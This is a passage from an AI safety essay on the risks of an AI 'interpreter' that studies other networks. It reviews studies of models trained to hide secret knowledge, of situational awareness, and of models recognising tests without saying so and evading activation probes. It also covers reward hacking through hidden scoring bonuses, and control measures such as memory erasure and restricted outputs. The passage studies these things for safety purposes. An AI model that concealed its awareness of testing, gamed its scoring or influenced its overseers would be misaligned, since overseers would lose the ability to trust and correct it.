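Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opposing king's defences. AlphaZero could then give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead in the long run. The grandmaster had put the bishop on a more natural square.

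The study was small and had no comparison group. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, though players this strong already do that.

The earlier stage, in which one network taught another, matters more for an interpreter. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the weaker version of AlphaZero did as well on new examples as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of playing against itself, even though nobody had put the concepts into words. An interpreter that kept training on examples from its targets might pick up their knowledge in the same way.

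But the weaker version already understood chess, while an interpreter without world knowledge would lack the background to understand what a chatbot knows. In a talk, *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), Been Kim, one of the study's authors, gives the example of the Korean word "jeong", which means an affection, weaker than love, that grows over time. Kim says that explaining it properly requires explaining a lot of Korean culture. An interpreter that found a chatbot's feature for jeong would have the same problem with nearly every related concept. It would probably pick up facts slowly at first, then faster as each one made others easier to understand.

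### Facts that a model was trained to hide

Researchers can also get facts out of a model that has learned to conceal them. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. One kind gave hints about a secret word. Another followed instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into a jumble of letters and digits. A third gave advice that suited the user's gender, which the model had to infer during training because no example stated it.

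A smaller language model then had to guess the secret. In the most effective methods, the researchers wrote the beginning of the target's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the target continue, or had it write the user's side of the conversation. These methods, which didn't involve looking inside the target, succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and the coded instructions, but much less often for the secret word.

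Tools that read activations also helped, but less, partly because a model doesn't need to use the secret to refuse a question. One of these tools, the logit lens, applies the network's final step to activations from an earlier layer to show which tokens are most likely at that point. This is only arithmetic, so an interpreter without world knowledge could do it and give people the token numbers, passing on the secret without understanding it.

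The model that guessed the secrets did need to understand them. It knew what the words meant, and Cywiński and colleagues had told it what kind of secret to look for. People could do the guessing for an interpreter that lacks general world knowledge.

### Inferring what no example states

An interpreter that keeps training could also learn facts that none of its examples contain. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and five unnamed ones. Paris, for example, appeared only as "City 50337", 16,900 km from Sydney. Every distance was at least 2,000 km, and no example identified an unnamed city. When asked to name the unnamed cities, the model was right 56% of the time on average.

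GPT-3.5 could do this because it had already learned where Sydney and the other cities were. An interpreter that had never learned geography could at best infer the places' relative positions.

Other tasks needed no geography. GPT-3.5 learned simple functions, such as adding 14, from examples that each showed one input and its output, and it could often write down the functions' definitions. Treutlein and colleagues also trained each of several models on flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "80%" a higher probability than models trained on the other coin did. This difference was enough to identify the coin for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all 8 copies of GPT-4.

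It takes at least 122 flips to tell the two coins apart with 90% confidence, so no single flip is enough to identify the coin. Developers who checked an interpreter's training examples one at a time would likewise miss a fact that shows up only across many examples.

The ability was unreliable, and the models failed to learn some of the functions. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and current models are much more capable than either. GPT-3.5 also did worse when the examples were in its prompt than when it trained on them, which is mildly encouraging for an interpreter with fixed weights. However, its prompt held at most 200 examples, and it wasn't allowed to reason step by step, which current models can do.

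### From networks in general to itself

An interpreter could easily learn that people train and test networks. But to learn about its own situation, it would also have to realise that it is itself a network.

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) include this step in their definition of situational awareness in *Taken out of context*. To be situationally aware, a model must know how people develop models like it, recognise which stage of development it is in, and know that all this applies to itself. They compare the last part to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He knows the fact but won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

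Chatbots get a lot of help with this step. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes situational awareness as ordinary knowledge plus the inferences a model draws from it. Developers encourage it because a chatbot is more useful if its instructions explain what it is and what people expect from it. An interpreter could work without that explanation, given only a network and a question about it.

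The interpreter might still work out what it is, especially if it had to study a copy of itself. Suppose an unrelated network would match the interpreter's answers half the time. If the target matched 20 answers in a row, the odds that it was a copy would rise by a factor of 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. The interpreter would have to compare the target's answers with its own to notice this, but that comparison is also a good way to predict what a similar network will do.

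Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can act on a description it saw in training when the prompt doesn't repeat it, a simpler ability that situational awareness would require. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which always answers in German, and then asked it to reply as each chatbot. Repeating the same descriptions in training made no clear difference. When the researchers reworded each one 300 times, GPT-3 behaved correctly 17% of the time, compared with 2% without the training. When the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts, the best score was 9%.

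These scores are low and come from models that are now very old. The prompts also told the models which chatbot to be, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can discover its own identity.

### Recognising a test

More recent models clearly can tell when people are testing them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised alignment tests and understood their purpose. Models may also recognise tests without mentioning it. AISI asked two Claude models after each conversation whether it had been a test, according to Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*:

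| Model | Identified tests when asked | Mentioned being tested unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

Anyone who looked only at the last column would conclude that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

Models can begin to distinguish tests from real conversations before they are trained as chatbots. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used probes on six open-weight models. Given one prompt from a test and one from a real conversation, the best probe for each model ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For two of the models, versions trained only to predict text already separated the two kinds of prompt to some extent. Some of this separation may reflect differences in style between test questions and ordinary conversation. An interpreter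 trained only on generated networks wouldn't have seen any conversations, but it could learn the distinction from a chatbot trained on them.

The interpreter might not even need to know what a conversation is to recognize a real job. Nearly all its practice networks would be small, so an enormous target would be a sign that the job was real.

Examining an interpreter's activations may not show whether it has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to one academic exam and 14.8% of answers to real users. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using ten probes, Activation Oracles and a method that translates activations into likely words, but none worked reliably. The tools were developed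 on the original model and might do better if researchers adapted them to the new one, but developers couldn't yet depend on them to confirm that an interpreter was unaware of its situation.

### Whether narrow training keeps goals narrow

An interpreter that understood its situation would be more worrying if it also had goals beyond its work. One argument is that narrow training prevents such goals. A program trained only to win at chess gains nothing by thinking about the outside world. Such thoughts use capacity that could go towards better moves, so training removes them, however large the program is. The same should apply to training on most of mathematics.

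One objection is that chess programs lack wider goals only because they aren't intelligent enough. People who discovered that they were living in a simulation would soon care about what was outside it, if only to stop anyone from switching it off. The reply is that people already have goals that such a discovery would affect, whereas training on chess never rewards a program for developing such goals.

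The argument does not apply to problems based on real-world data, or to an AI that studies itself, since the AI is part of the real world. An interpreter could fall under both exceptions. A chatbot's weights come from real-world data, and an interpreter that studied networks like itself would learn about its own design. Knowing how people train networks would also help it predict what those networks do, so training would reward that knowledge.

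However, an interpreter could know about the world without having goals about it. If a computer scores the interpreter's predictions by running experiments, the score doesn't depend on what people do with its explanations, so training gives it no direct reason to influence them, whereas if people score the explanations, it could raise its score by influencing them. Under this argument, an AI that modifies itself might also strengthen a slight interest in the outside world, so using an interpreter to redesign its own successors would be riskier than using it to inspect other networks.

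A flaw in automatic scoring could also make outside knowledge useful. Berglund and colleagues gave a small language model a score of up to 1 for writing a positive film review as a chatbot called Pangolin, and a hidden bonus of 10 for writing in German. A model that had read about Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, while a model without that reading never found the bonus. An interpreter that had learned how people usually build scoring programs might find flaws in its own in much the same way. Nobody has tested the wider claim about goals on an interpreter.

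### What the remedies would cost

Limiting an interpreter to simple networks, such as those that sort or play Go, gives the strongest protection. But inspecting chatbots is the main reason to want an interpreter, and this one couldn't do it. Developers could compromise by showing it a few layers of a chatbot, with the tokens given as numbers. People would have to choose the layers, and the interpreter would miss any part of the mechanism outside them.

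Erasing an interpreter's memory between jobs slows its work. Suppose it needs three hours to become familiar with a chatbot and one hour to answer each question about it. Fifty questions would take 53 hours if it remembered the chatbot and 200 hours if it started afresh each time. Developers could let it keep its notes until it had finished with that chatbot, but it would then collect more facts before losing them. Freezing its weights would also mean it could never improve through experience with large models.

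Restricting what the interpreter can write makes it harder for it to mislead people. If it must choose each answer from a list of 1,000 possible mechanisms, an answer carries at most about 10 bits of information, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. A hundred answers then carry at most about 1,000 bits, roughly as much as 125 characters of plain text, which leaves little room for persuasion. But the restriction doesn't stop the interpreter from learning. It also prevents the interpreter from reporting mechanisms that nobody thought to list, which may be the most important ones to find.

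Developers could make it harder for the interpreter to recognise itself by not giving it targets that resemble it. They would then lose the advantage that Li, Guo and colleagues found in using a copy of the target to describe the target's features.
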